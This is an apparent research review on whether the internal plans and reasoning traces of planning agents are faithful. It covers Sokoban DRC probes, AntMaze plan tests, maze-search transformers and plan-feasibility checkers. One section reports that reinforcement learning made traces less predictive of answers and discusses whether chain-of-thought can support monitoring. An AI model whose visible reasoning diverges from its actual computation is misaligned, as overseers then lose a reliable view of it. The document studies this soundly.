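The effect of an edit still depends on the layer. In the second layer, an arrow for the agent worked very well, but an arrow for the box did no better than random numbers. In the third layer, the arrow for the box worked better than the one for the agent.

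The layer where probes are more accurate isn't always the better one to edit. In a nine-layer variant of DRC, probes for box movements were slightly more accurate on the eighth layer than on the sixth, but edits to the sixth layer rerouted boxes much more often. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers hold an accurate copy of the plan, but the network changes it at only one of them. Something similar could be true of a Planning Transformer.

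### How a plan turns back at a wall

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a separately trained DRC agent builds its plan. They examined the agent's memory directly instead of using probes. The memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of these, which they named path channels, high values show where a box or the agent will go. For example, if a box is on a square where a "down" channel is high, the agent will push it down.

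To check whether these channels matter, they erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, which might make the comparison unfair, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random. The share still fell by 41.3%.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move, and compared the results with edits based on probes:

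| What they edited | Share of moves changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results support this mainly for the agent's own movements, since for boxes, edits using the probes worked almost as well as edits to the channels. The test is also narrower than Bush and colleagues' because it counts a single changed move rather than a whole changed route. Edits to the channels that hold only the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels don't contain a route that could be drawn.

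#### Extending a path and giving it up

The network starts a path at each box and each target. At every update, small sets of weights called kernels copy high values from one square to the next in the same direction, so the path grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker kernels start turns, so the path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

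In the path channels, walls produce negative values that stop the path from growing. The same kernels then carry these values back along the path, weakening it square by square until a different branch replaces it. DRC learned this process, known as backtracking, without anyone building it in.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a 20-by-20 level where the path from the target runs into a dead end. Normally, negative values at the wall erase the dead end, and the network finds the correct route. When the researchers made those values positive, the plan continued through the wall, and the network missed the correct route. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, summarise this as making "the agent ignore the wall", but only the plan passed through the wall, because the game never lets a player or a box do so.

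They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. With the edit, the path kept its strength in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future and 48.9% for those that hold moves in the next ten steps or so. The lower rate makes sense because negative values in those channels have other functions, such as deciding between two directions. Both rates describe only the plan, not what the agent then did.

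The researchers caused this plan to cross a wall by disabling the signal that normally marks the wall. Nobody has identified a comparable signal in the Planning Transformer, which has no map in its input.

#### A failure explained and repaired

The same research includes a convincing case in which a picture of the plan explained a failure. The agent had trained on small boards and failed on some large ones, including zigzag mazes bigger than 15 by 15. Maps of the path channels on a 40-by-40 level showed the plan fading out after 10 to 15 squares, before its two ends could meet. This suggested that the weights that extend paths were too weak for long distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. Strengthening the weights also let it solve the 40-by-40 level, but strengthening them too much made the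 plan get stuck in loops.

The picture led to a specific explanation, which implied a repair that worked. Clinton and Lieck's drawing of the stuck ant only suggested an explanation.

Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen route. They found the same main mechanisms in four other DRC networks that they trained separately, but did not test other types of network.

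### A protocol for the Planning Transformer

These studies suggest testing the Planning Transformer's plans for both forecast value and faithfulness, but nobody seems to have published either test. Comparing the agent with and without plans doesn't change what a plan contains. The closest experiment on a related maze agent, CoGHP, added noise to the agent's subgoals but didn't substitute a different route.

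#### Measuring forecast value

The test runs should have many different starts and goals, not just the two corners that Clinton and Lieck used. One network would learn to predict the ant's path from its state and goal, and a second from the same information plus the current plan. Both would learn from the same runs, all in one maze, so that even the network without the plan could learn where the walls are.

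They could predict which corridor the ant will enter next, and where it will be 10, 50 and 100 steps later. The longer horizons matter because the agent replaces its plan every 10 steps. If the baseline predicts the right corridor 80% of the time without the plan and 90% with it, the plan adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, however well the drawings seem to match.

A separate score should cover whether the ant will get stuck in the next 50 steps. This score needs many runs because most succeed.

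#### Swapping and bending the plan

To test whether the ant follows its plan, the researcher needs a junction where the left and right routes both lead to the goal. The researcher then overwrites the ten keypoints with positions from a recorded walk along one of the routes. Recorded walks are a good source because the network trained on plans of that kind. Both plans should end at the goal, so that neither contradicts the goal coordinates.

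If the researcher replaces only one plan, the agent will discard it after 10 steps, probably before the ant has reached the junction. The researcher should therefore supply a new plan for the same route at each replanning, with positions relative to the ant's current position.

The effect of the plan is then a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{left plan}) - P(\text{left} \mid \text{right plan})$$

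If ants go left in 90% of runs with the left plan and 10% of runs with the right plan, the effect is 80 percentage points, and the plan largely determines the route. At 60% and 55%, the plan makes little difference. With 100 runs of each kind, that 5-point gap could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points.

It would also be important to run the agent with its own plans, because an ant that goes left when given the left plan might have gone left anyway. Similarly, *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that agents for fixing software still showed traces of a standard sequence of phases when their instructions contained no plan.

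For a finer measurement, the researcher could bend the plan by moving one keypoint half a metre sideways within a wide corridor, then measure how far the ant's path moves. Repeating this for each keypoint would show whether the ant follows the nearest ones, the distant ones or the whole plan. It would also test Clinton and Lieck's interpretation of their attention map, that the network uses the middle of the plan as its immediate target.

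#### Restarting a stuck ant

The same method could determine why the ant stopped at the wall. A simulator can save the ant's complete state when it stops, then restart it from that state under different conditions. In one set of restarts, the ant keeps the wall-crossing plan. In a second, it gets a recorded route around the wall. In a third, the simulator holds the wall-crossing plan fixed and adds noise to the joint torques.

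If the ant walks away only when given the new route, the bad plan was keeping it there. If noise frees it while the plan stays the same, the ant was probably frozen in an unfamiliar posture. The researcher could restart from about 50 steps earlier, when the ant was still walking, to find out whether a bad plan also brought it to the wall.

The reverse experiment gives a healthy ant a plan that crosses a wall. Any strange plan might disrupt the network, so some ants should get an equally distorted plan that stays in open space, much as Bush and colleagues compared their edits with random ones. If many more ants get stuck with the wall-crossing plan, then planning a path through a wall is itself a cause of failure.

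## Transformers trained on maze search traces

Some transformers solve mazes entirely in text. They first write a search trace, which records the steps of a search algorithm, and then a route. A program can check every line of the trace, so researchers can count how often a correct route follows a faulty trace. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for networks of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. It also reports that networks trained on traces copied from the wrong mazes found more correct routes, in nearly every test, than networks trained on the proper traces. A network can therefore benefit from writing text that looks like planning even when the content is wrong. It is less clear how far this applies to a Planning Transformer.

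### Writing down a search

The traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. A* keeps a list of cells it could examine next and gives each cell $n$ a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ estimates the steps still to go. In these mazes, $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score from the list and adds its free neighbours. When it reaches the goal, it follows its steps back to recover the route.

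Suppose a three-by-three maze has its start at (0, 0), its goal at (2, 0), and walls at (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The trace begins like this:

| Line of the trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | List the start: 0 steps so far, an estimated 2 to go |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | Examine the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | List its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | Examine that neighbour |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | List a cell that is a dead end |
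| create 1 1 c2 c2 | List a cell on the way to the goal |

A* examines (1, 1) next, because its score is 4 and the dead end's is 6. The full trace has 11 lines for a route of four moves, and it includes a cell that is not on the route.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this format in *Beyond A\**. Their networks did better when trained to write a trace before the route, and those that did so needed about a tenth as many training examples as a larger network that wrote only routes. In one set of tests, the networks with traces reproduced A*'s output, which ran to thousands of tokens, without error for more than 90% of new mazes. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that their final network, Searchformer, "robustly follows" the steps of the search.

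Lehnert and colleagues made Searchformer by retraining a network on its own shortest successful outputs for Sokoban puzzles. After three rounds, its traces were 26.8% shorter on average than A*'s. By then, as they acknowledge, the network was no longer imitating A*, so its trace can't be a record of an A* search. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the traces of the group's maze networks and found a significant number of correct routes with invalid traces at every size from 15 to 175 million parameters.

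Their checker replays a trace line by line and keeps its own lists of open and examined cells. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, enters a wall, lists a cell that doesn't touch the one just examined, or examines a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal, and the route recovered from the replay must match the one the network wrote. The checker doesn't test whether cells are examined in the order A* would use, so a valid trace follows these rules but may differ from the search A* would have made.

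### Correct routes from invalid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained each network on 500,000 mazes and tested it on 1,000 mazes from each of five types. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells unless the agent doubles back. Cave mazes have open chambers, and random-wall mazes have walls scattered over 30% to 50% of their cells. Both types can contain loops.

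Each column of the table gives the percentage of correct routes for one network, named after its training data. The figures in brackets are the percentage of those routes that came with a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Wilson, routes only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random-wall, correct traces | Random-wall, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
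| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Cave | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Random-wall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

When trained on correct traces, the Wilson network found the route in 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and it wrote a valid trace before 97.7% of those routes. Even on random-wall mazes, the network trained on them wrote an invalid trace before about one in five correct routes.

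Validity fell much further on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with a separate network trained on only 50,000 Wilson mazes, whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, the network found 67.8% of the routes, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2%, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

One bad line makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace may be almost entirely correct, and a longer trace has more chances to contain an error. At five tokens per line, traces for the hardest mazes have about 850 lines. If errors were independent, a validity of 51.8% would mean about one bad line in 1,300, compared with about one in 3,500 in the familiar range, where traces have about 450 lines. At that lower rate, nearly 80% of the 850-line traces would still have been valid. Length therefore explains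 only part of the drop, and the network also made more errors per line on unfamiliar mazes.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues made the swapped training data by pairing each maze and its correct route with the trace of another maze. The network learned to write a plausible search of some other maze and then solve the maze it was given. On Wilson mazes, it found 83.3% of the routes, slightly more than the network trained on correct traces, although none of its traces was valid.

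The difference was much larger for networks trained on random-wall mazes. The network trained on swapped traces found 89.1% of the routes in new random-wall mazes, while the one trained on correct traces found 56.2%. A second pair of networks, trained from different random starting weights, scored 86.8% and 64.9%. The paper also gives validity figures for the second pair, but they seem to be percentages of all answers rather than of correct answers, which would make them not comparable with the figures in the table.

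Writing a trace clearly helped, since the Wilson network that wrote only routes solved 10.0% of new Wilson mazes. One possible reason is that every extra token, whatever it is, gives a transformer another round of computation before answering. Another is that a fixed style of output gives the network a familiar setting in which to produce the route. Valmeekam and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and conclude that traces need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. In a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces lowered the share of routes found to 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%, but swapping all of them gave a score at least as high as correct traces did.

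The swapped traces did not help a larger network. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, and trained it further on Wilson mazes with the search written out in English:

| Further training | Wilson | Depth-first | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Routes only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

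They present this as support for their main finding because swapped traces raised scores well above those of the untrained model. But a model trained on routes alone is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, swapped traces made the model slightly worse on two types of maze and much worse on the third. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, and every correct route there came with a valid trace. The results from the smaller networks therefore don't justify concluding that the content of a trace never matters.

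### Where the traces go wrong

Valmeekam and colleagues also recorded the first error in each trace. The percentages below appear to pool all five maze types, giving 5,000 answers per network.

| First error | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped | Random-wall, correct traces | Random-wall, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | 35.76 | 10.10 | 31.12 | 4.46 |
| Examines a cell that isn't on the list | 10.24 | 59.38 | 18.00 | 61.40 |
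| Trace disagrees with the route | 8.24 | 0.00 | 6.72 | 0.00 |
| Enters a wall | 2.98 | 30.52 | 3.34 | 34.14 |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| No error | 42.60 | 0.00 | 39.72 | 0.00 |

For the Wilson network with correct traces, entering a wall was the first error in 2.98% of answers. With swapped traces, the figure was 30.52%, because a free cell in one maze is often a wall in another. Plotting these traces on the map would show a search going through walls, but in Wilson mazes the network usually went on to write a correct route.

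The opposite problem occurs in the 8.24% of answers where the trace and the route disagree. The search is sound and reaches the goal, but the network then writes a different route. That route is almost certainly wrong, because in mazes without loops any other route would have to double back, and in the other two types this network never found a correct route. So in about 410 of the 5,000 answers, the network wrote a search that contained the right solution and then failed for a reason the trace doesn't show.

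Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct route, but their own figures suggest that it predicted one quite well for the Wilson network with correct traces. About 98% of the traces that passed the check came with a correct route, compared with about 3% of those that failed. Part of this gap arises because the checker also rejects traces that disagree with the route. If those traces count as sound, the 98% falls to about 82%. The test also includes two maze types on which the network always failed, which makes prediction easier. Even so, knowing whether the search was sound would have helped an observer a lot in predicting whether the route was correct.

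#### After reinforcement learning

This changed when Valmeekam and colleagues trained the networks further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces the ones that earn more reward than the others. The reward usually depends on the final answer and not on the trace.

The network trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces went from finding correct routes in 56.2% of those mazes to 89.1%, while the share of those correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share fell mostly because the network found more correct routes with invalid traces, which rose from about 11% to 50% of all answers, while correct routes with valid traces fell only from about 46% to 39%. Across all five maze types, answers with invalid traces were correct about 10% of the time before this training and about 53% after it, so an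 invalid trace went from a strong sign of a wrong route to a very weak one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The Wilson network's score on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while its traces remained about as valid. The network with swapped traces reached 99.5% without ever producing a valid trace.

The Planning Transformer is trained on recordings, so it is never rewarded for getting a good result from a bad plan. If a developer later fine-tuned the agent on reward alone, its plan drawings could become less accurate even as its success rate rose. After such training, anyone who relies on the drawings should measure again how well they predict the agent's behavior.

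### Does the network use its trace?

The swapped networks succeed without a valid trace, but the normal networks may still use theirs. Swapping the training data produces a different network, which learns not to rely on its trace because the trace contains nothing about the current maze. Training on correct traces should teach a network to use them.

The results even fit the view that normal networks depend on their traces. Errors in a trace should hurt a network only if it relies on the trace. Swapped traces had their largest advantage in the cave and random-wall mazes, where even the network trained on correct random-wall traces often went wrong. Malformed lines spoiled 31.12% of that network's traces, compared with 4.46% of its swapped counterpart's. But difficult mazes may have caused the bad traces and the bad routes separately.

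To test directly whether the network uses its trace, a researcher could swap the trace and leave the network unchanged, just as one could swap a Planning Transformer's plan. In a maze with two equally short routes, the researcher would supply a valid trace for each route in turn and see whether the network's answer follows it. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report such a test. They checked whether traces are valid, which doesn't show whether the network uses them, because it could follow a flawed trace closely or ignore a flawless one it had written.

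#### When the content matters

Whether a network needs a valid trace probably depends on the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on synthetic school arithmetic. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in each animal and the number of animals in each marsh. A program can check whether every step of a solution uses the right quantities.

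The networks were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. Within that range, the network with correct traces solved almost every problem, while the one with swapped traces solved 82% and the one without traces 88%. On problems with 20 operations, the network with correct traces solved 83%, the one with swapped traces 17%, and the one without traces 18%. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%, so the swapped traces didn't help on these longer problems.

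Puduppully and colleagues suggest a reason why the arithmetic results differ from the maze results. The unfamiliar mazes have different layouts but the same grid size, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more steps in sequence. With enough steps, the network can't do them all internally and has to write down intermediate results. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes without writing any trace, which suggests that many of the mazes don't require written intermediate results.

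A trace that the network needed could still be invalid. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers from the network trained on correct traces came with invalid traces, and in about half of these the checker found the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. In 353 of the 750 cases, though, the mistake was harmless because the network either used the wrong quantity but got the right value, or later multiplied a wrong value by zero. A maze trace can likewise be invalid because of a harmless mistake, such as one in a side corridor that the route doesn't use. To judge whether a mistake explains a failure, we need to know whether correcting it would have changed the answer.

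#### From traces to Planning Tokens

A search trace records how a route was found, including dead ends, so it often contains cells that the agent will never enter. A Planning Transformer's Planning Token, by contrast, predicts where the agent will be. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, the closer counterpart to a plan is the route that the network writes at the end. That route is already the final answer, and no legged agent has to carry it out.

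Planning Tokens are also easier to test against behaviour than trace lines. If a token predicts that the ant will be at (20, 13) in 50 steps, an observer can check whether the ant gets there. A trace line that puts (0, 2) on the list doesn't predict movement, so an observer can check only whether the line follows the rules of the search.

The swapping experiment would still be worth repeating in AntMaze, with one Planning Transformer trained on proper plans and another on plans taken from unrelated runs. If both reached the goal equally often, the benefit of plans would have little to do with where they lead. This result is unlikely, because when Badrinath and colleagues gave a related agent less accurate waypoints, its score eventually fell to about what it was without waypoints.

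### The argument over reading traces

In a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers argue more broadly that people should not treat the text a model writes before its answer as a view of its thinking. Some of this text may make sense to a reader, but this could be a coincidence, because the model learned from text that made sense to people. They worry that a plausible trace leads users to trust a wrong answer, and they recommend checking the answer itself.

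*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about trace length, which people often take as a sign that the model is working harder on a difficult problem. For a network trained on Wilson mazes, a long trace was more a sign of unfamiliarity than of difficulty. The rank correlation between the length of its traces and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. When given 100 nearly trivial problems, with the start and goal in open space, the network solved five and often kept writing until it ran out of room.

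Kambhampati and colleagues don't object to research into how intermediate tokens help the model itself, which would include the intervention experiments in Sokoban. They also exempt messages that a model sends to outside tools, because the tool has to be able to interpret them. A Planning Token falls between these two cases, since it never leaves the network but training ties it to a position in the maze.

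METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but argues that most safety work does not need a complete and accurate account of every step. METR treats a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, and its experiments suggest that the trace might contain enough information to monitor the model in practice. Puduppully and colleagues cite evaluations that found most current language models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

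*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) distinguishes incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. It criticises tests that give a model a hint and count its trace as unfaithful whenever the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. The same distinction applies to AntMaze, where a plan drawing leaves out the ant's posture, but the ant may still follow the positions shown.

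The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether a trace explains how the network reached its answer, and METR asks whether reading the trace helps an observer. By METR's standard, the Wilson network's maze traces helped a good deal, even though some correct routes had invalid traces. The random-wall network's traces helped much less after reinforcement learning. No one could have predicted either result from how convincing the traces looked, so anyone using traces to monitor a network has to measure how well they work for that network and task.

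### Looking for walls inside the network

When a network writes a route through a wall, it may have the wrong map, or it may have the right map and fail to use it. The trace alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the network's internal signals might.

In an early attempt, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, with fewer than about ten million parameters, to write routes without a search trace. The input listed every pair of connected cells in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The researchers then took the network's internal signals at a single token, the marker that begins the route. For each side of each cell, they trained a linear probe to predict from those signals whether there was a wall.

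In the best network, the probes recovered most of the maze by the second layer, with an average accuracy above 90%. This average somewhat overstates how much of the maze the network represents, because the outer walls are always there and a probe can get them right without using the network's signals. The inner walls vary from maze to maze, so the probes had to get those from the signals.

The same network still wrote routes through walls. On six-by-six mazes, 99.2% of its routes ended at the goal, but only 84.0% crossed no walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, larger than the fully connected mazes in its training data, 98.4% ended at the goal and fewer than 30% were valid. Information about the walls was present in the network, at least on the smaller mazes, so a wall-crossing route is weak evidence that a network has inferred a passage where there is none. Clinton and Lieck took their picture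 of the stuck ant as evidence of such an inference.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found that the probes and the network's routes improved most at the same points in training. They call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses its map, since they didn't change the map to see whether the route changed.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, ran that experiment on two newer networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of probes. This is a second network that rewrites the internal signals as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In one of the maze-solving networks, each connection between two cells corresponded to a single number in this list. When the researchers switched on the number for a connection that didn't exist, the network could write a route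 through the wall between the two cells.

Here, a false belief about the maze caused a wall-crossing route, the explanation Clinton and Lieck proposed for their ant, but the researchers had introduced the error themselves. In the other network, adding a connection changed the route as intended in only 35% of cases, and removing connections failed completely because that network couldn't handle the longer inputs the test required. Overall, Spies and colleagues found it easier to add a passage than to remove one.

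Wall probes would be uninformative for a Planning Transformer trained in a single AntMaze layout. The walls never move, so a probe could give the same correct answer every time without using the network's signals. A fair test would need an agent trained on many layouts, with enough information in its input to tell which one it was in.

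## Detecting impossible plans automatically

Clinton and Lieck suggest that a second model could read an agent's plans and stop an unsafe one before the agent carries it out. They mention the idea in one sentence, call it theoretical, and report no test of it. Other researchers have built such checkers for similar planners. The best are fairly good at spotting plans that pass through walls, but an agent with such a plan often reaches its goal anyway.

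In AntMaze, a checker would have to test ten positions within ten time steps, before the agent replaces the plan. With a map, a short program can test whether any keypoint is inside a wall, without a second model. A learned checker is useful where there is no map, and it has to learn from recordings which plans are possible.

The agent also needs a way to proceed after the checker rejects a plan. Running the Planning Transformer again should only produce the same plan. The agent could keep its previous plan, stop, or hand control to a person. Planners that start from random numbers can generate a different plan instead, and most research on checkers concerns these planners.

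### Planning by removing noise

A diffusion planner produces all the positions of a route at once. During training, random noise distorts recorded routes, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a plan, the planner starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a smooth route remains. Throughout, it keeps the first position fixed at the start and the last at the goal. Diffuser, from 2022, is an influential example.

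The initial noise is sampled without regard to walls, so many positions start inside them and the network has to move them out. Because the two ends are fixed, a plan can start and finish correctly even if its middle is impossible. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), which introduced the segment-joining planner CompDiffuser, shows a nine-segment plan for a giant ant maze in which the second segment passes through walls. The paper suggests generating several plans and rejecting the impossible ones.

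Many planners already generate several candidate plans, but they pick the one with the highest predicted reward. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that this score doesn't test whether the agent can carry out the plan's first steps. A plan that cuts through a wall could even score highest because it is short.

### The restoration gap

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, use the planner itself to check its plans. They add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion network remove it, and measure how far the restored plan is from the original. The average distance over many random distortions is the restoration gap:

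$$\text{gap}(\tau) = E_\epsilon \,\|\tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\|$$

Here $\tau$ is the plan, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. If a plan follows a familiar corridor, the network should bring it back to roughly the same place. If the plan cuts through a wall, the network was not trained on anything like it and will probably turn it into a different route.

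The checker flags a plan when its gap exceeds a threshold. Lee, Kim and Choi prove that a suitable threshold limits both kinds of error, flagging a good plan and missing a bad one, to a rate of at most $2\delta$ each. The proof relies on the network's "score", which measures how strongly the network pulls a plan towards the recorded data. It assumes that the score's size never exceeds some value $C$ for normal plans and is always at least $C + \Delta$ for impossible ones, with

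$$\Delta \ge \frac{2\sqrt{d} + 2\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta}}{\sigma}$$

where $d$ is how many numbers the plan contains. For a plan of 20 numbers and an error limit of 2%, $\Delta$ must be at least about $23/\sigma$. Ordinary noise of size $\sigma$ produces a score of only about $4.5/\sigma$ in a plan of that length, so the assumption is demanding. The theorem shows that the test works if the network already separates good plans from bad ones very sharply. A network that has wrongly learned that a passage exists may give the false route a small score, and the test would then pass it.

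A good plan can also have a large gap. If two routes lead to the goal, heavy noise may erase the difference between them, and the network may restore a plan for one route as a plan for the other.

Lee, Kim and Choi tested the idea in Maze2D, the simpler benchmark on which AntMaze is based. They sorted Diffuser's plans for the large maze by whether they passed through a wall. The plans that did had larger gaps, and plans with larger gaps also performed worse. They present the separation as histograms rather than as error rates at a chosen threshold.

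They then used the gap to improve plans instead of stopping them. A second network, the gap predictor, estimates the gap while the planner is still removing noise, and nudges the plan towards a smaller one. These are the resulting scores, which can exceed 100 in the mazes:

| Task | Diffuser | With gap guidance | With regularised guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
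| Maze2D, medium | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Maze2D, large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Stacking blocks, any order | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking blocks, set order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

Guidance clearly improved the plans in the large maze and in block stacking, but only slightly in the easier mazes. These results don't measure how many bad plans a safeguard would catch.

The last column of the table concerns the gap predictor's mistakes. Guidance can steer plans towards these mistakes, producing bad plans that the predictor rates highly. With a larger planning budget, the version without regularisation got worse. An independent safeguard therefore needs a checker that isn't also used to shape the plans.

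#### Marking the offending step

The gap predictor can also indicate which part of a plan looks wrong. An attribution map scores each step by how much it contributed to the predicted gap. In the published Maze2D examples, the highlighted steps cross walls or change direction abruptly. In a block-stacking example, the map highlights the steps where the robot arm knocks over the tower while placing the last block. In successful examples, it doesn't highlight the picking and stacking.

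The map is more specific than a drawing of the plan, and nobody has to spot the wall by eye. But it explains only the predictor's output. Testing whether a highlighted step caused a failure would require repairing that step alone and running the plan again.

### Planning through recorded positions

Wang, Oba and colleagues (2023), in *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer*, tried to stop the planner from producing impossible plans. They found that Diffuser often planned through obstacles when the start and goal were missing from its training data, and that a small change to either often caused this.

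Moving every planned position to the nearest recorded one does not fix a plan that passes through a wall. Wang and colleagues explain that the positions inside the wall end up in clusters on either side of it, and an agent following the plan still walks into the wall.

The method uses recorded positions throughout. In training, it swaps each point of a recorded route for a random recorded position nearby, and gradually increases the distance allowed until the points are scattered across the maze. The network learns to turn the scattered points back into the route. To make a new plan, the method starts from random recorded positions, then alternates between restoring a route with the network and swapping the route's points for recorded positions within a shrinking distance.

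The table compares the percentage of successful runs:

| Task | Diffuser | Recorded positions |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Maze with narrow passages | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Pick and place | 92.4 | 95.8 |
| Pick and place around a wall | 46.7 | 70.9 |
| Push a block | 70.6 | 89.9 |
| Push a block around an obstacle | 58.6 | 71.0 |

In the mazes, the method made little difference or slightly reduced performance. Diffuser reached the goal in every run in the plain maze, so if it planned any routes through walls there, they didn't stop it from reaching the goal. The best evidence that the method helps with obstacles is the pick-and-place task, where it raised the score by 24 points with a wall and only 3 without. In the pushing task, it helped more without the obstacle than with it, so better obstacle avoidance can't fully explain the gains.

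Wang and colleagues report that the method works poorly in places with few recordings and is sensitive to the number of restoration steps. It also can't guarantee that a route is possible, because two consecutive recorded positions may still be on opposite sides of a thin wall.

### Learning what the agent can reach

In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built a checker for individual subgoals, which they call targets. Some targets are permanently unreachable because no such state exists. Others are temporarily unreachable, meaning the state exists but the agent can't reach it from its current state.

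The main test is a grid game in which the agent avoids lava and collects a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. A board with no agent on it is permanently unreachable. A state in which the agent has no sword becomes unreachable once the agent picks up the sword, because the agent can't drop it. In AntMaze, a position inside a wall is permanently unreachable. If the ant has fallen on its back and can't get up, it also can't reach any other position in the maze, although a map of the walls wouldn't show this.

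The checker, called a feasibility evaluator, learns how many steps $D$ the agent needs to get from state $s$ to target $g$. After each move to a new state $s'$, it updates its estimate:

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

$D(s', g)$ is zero if $s'$ matches the target and infinite if the run ends without reaching it. For an unreachable target, the updates keep adding steps and never arrive at zero, so the estimate grows. In practice, the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, with one last category for long distances. Adding up the probabilities for one to five steps gives the chance of arriving within five steps.

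The choice of training examples matters because an agent's own runs contain only states it reached. Zhao and colleagues take half of their targets from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the same task, and a quarter from the generator that proposes subgoals. For example, pairing a run that collects the sword first with a state from a run that collects the shield first teaches the evaluator that an agent holding the sword can't reach a state with only the shield. A checker for AntMaze plans would need similar examples, since no recorded ant walks through a wall. It would also have to train on the planner's own bad plans.

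In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's targets were permanently unreachable and about 5% temporarily so. If each plan contained three targets, each with an independent 8% chance of being unreachable, 22% of plans would contain at least one unreachable target. A planner that favors short routes might produce even more such plans, because an impossible target can look like a shortcut.

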